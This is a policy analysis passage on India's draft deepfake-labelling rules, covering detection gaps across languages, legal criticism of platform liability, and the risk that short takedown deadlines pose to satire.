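In June 2025 a fake news clip showed the actor Shah Rukh Khan promoting an app that promised easy income. Shaikh (2025), in *Inside India's Attempt to Tame Deepfakes*, describes how fact-checkers at Factly, in Hyderabad, examined it. The new rules require whoever posts such a clip to declare it synthetic, but a swindler will lie, and he can make the clip on his own computer with free software that adds no label. The platform must then rely on its detection tools, which Shaikh reports do not work consistently across languages. A tool that performs well in English may miss a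 fake in Odia, whose speakers may also have fewer fact-checkers.

Labels could even help the swindler a little. Once people get used to seeing them on synthetic videos, they may assume a video without one is real.

Policy Circle's *Why AI deepfakes regulation in India will fall short* adds legal risks and human biases to the technical gaps. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas complained that the draft punished platforms for missing labels but let the deepfake's maker escape. That overstates the case, since cheating by impersonation online was already punishable by up to three years in prison. But the police have to find the culprit first, and platforms are much easier to find. The Takshashila Institution's *Do deepfakes need separate regulations* (2025) objected that the draft did not define "reasonable" checking and that platforms might adopt intrusive methods. It pointed to a Danish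 proposal to give people a right over their own likeness, but doubted it would be easy to apply. Such a right would let Mandanna sue whoever posted the video, but only if she could identify them.

The government's case for labels is that thousands of people may believe a fake before a fact-checker exposes it. LiveLaw's *Deepfakes & Deception* supports this reasoning and describes the draft as a move from removing content afterwards towards telling viewers at the start what they are watching. Labels work for synthetic content whose makers don't wish to deceive, such as an advertisement with an AI-made presenter, and this is probably a large share of all synthetic content.

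The free-speech objection concerns people who don't mean to deceive. Policy Circle's *Deepfake regulation must not chill free speech* calls for the law to separate fraud, harassment and satire. If a comedian clones a minister's voice and has him sing about potholes, the clip is lawful under the new rules as long as it is labelled, and the government can fairly say that a small notice doesn't silence anyone. The short deadlines are a greater threat. If the minister complains of impersonation, the platform has two hours to decide whether the song is a joke, and it risks its safe harbour only if it leaves the clip up, so most platforms would take it down. MeitY could reduce that risk by keeping the two-hour limit for intimate images and giving platforms a few days to judge complaints about political satire.
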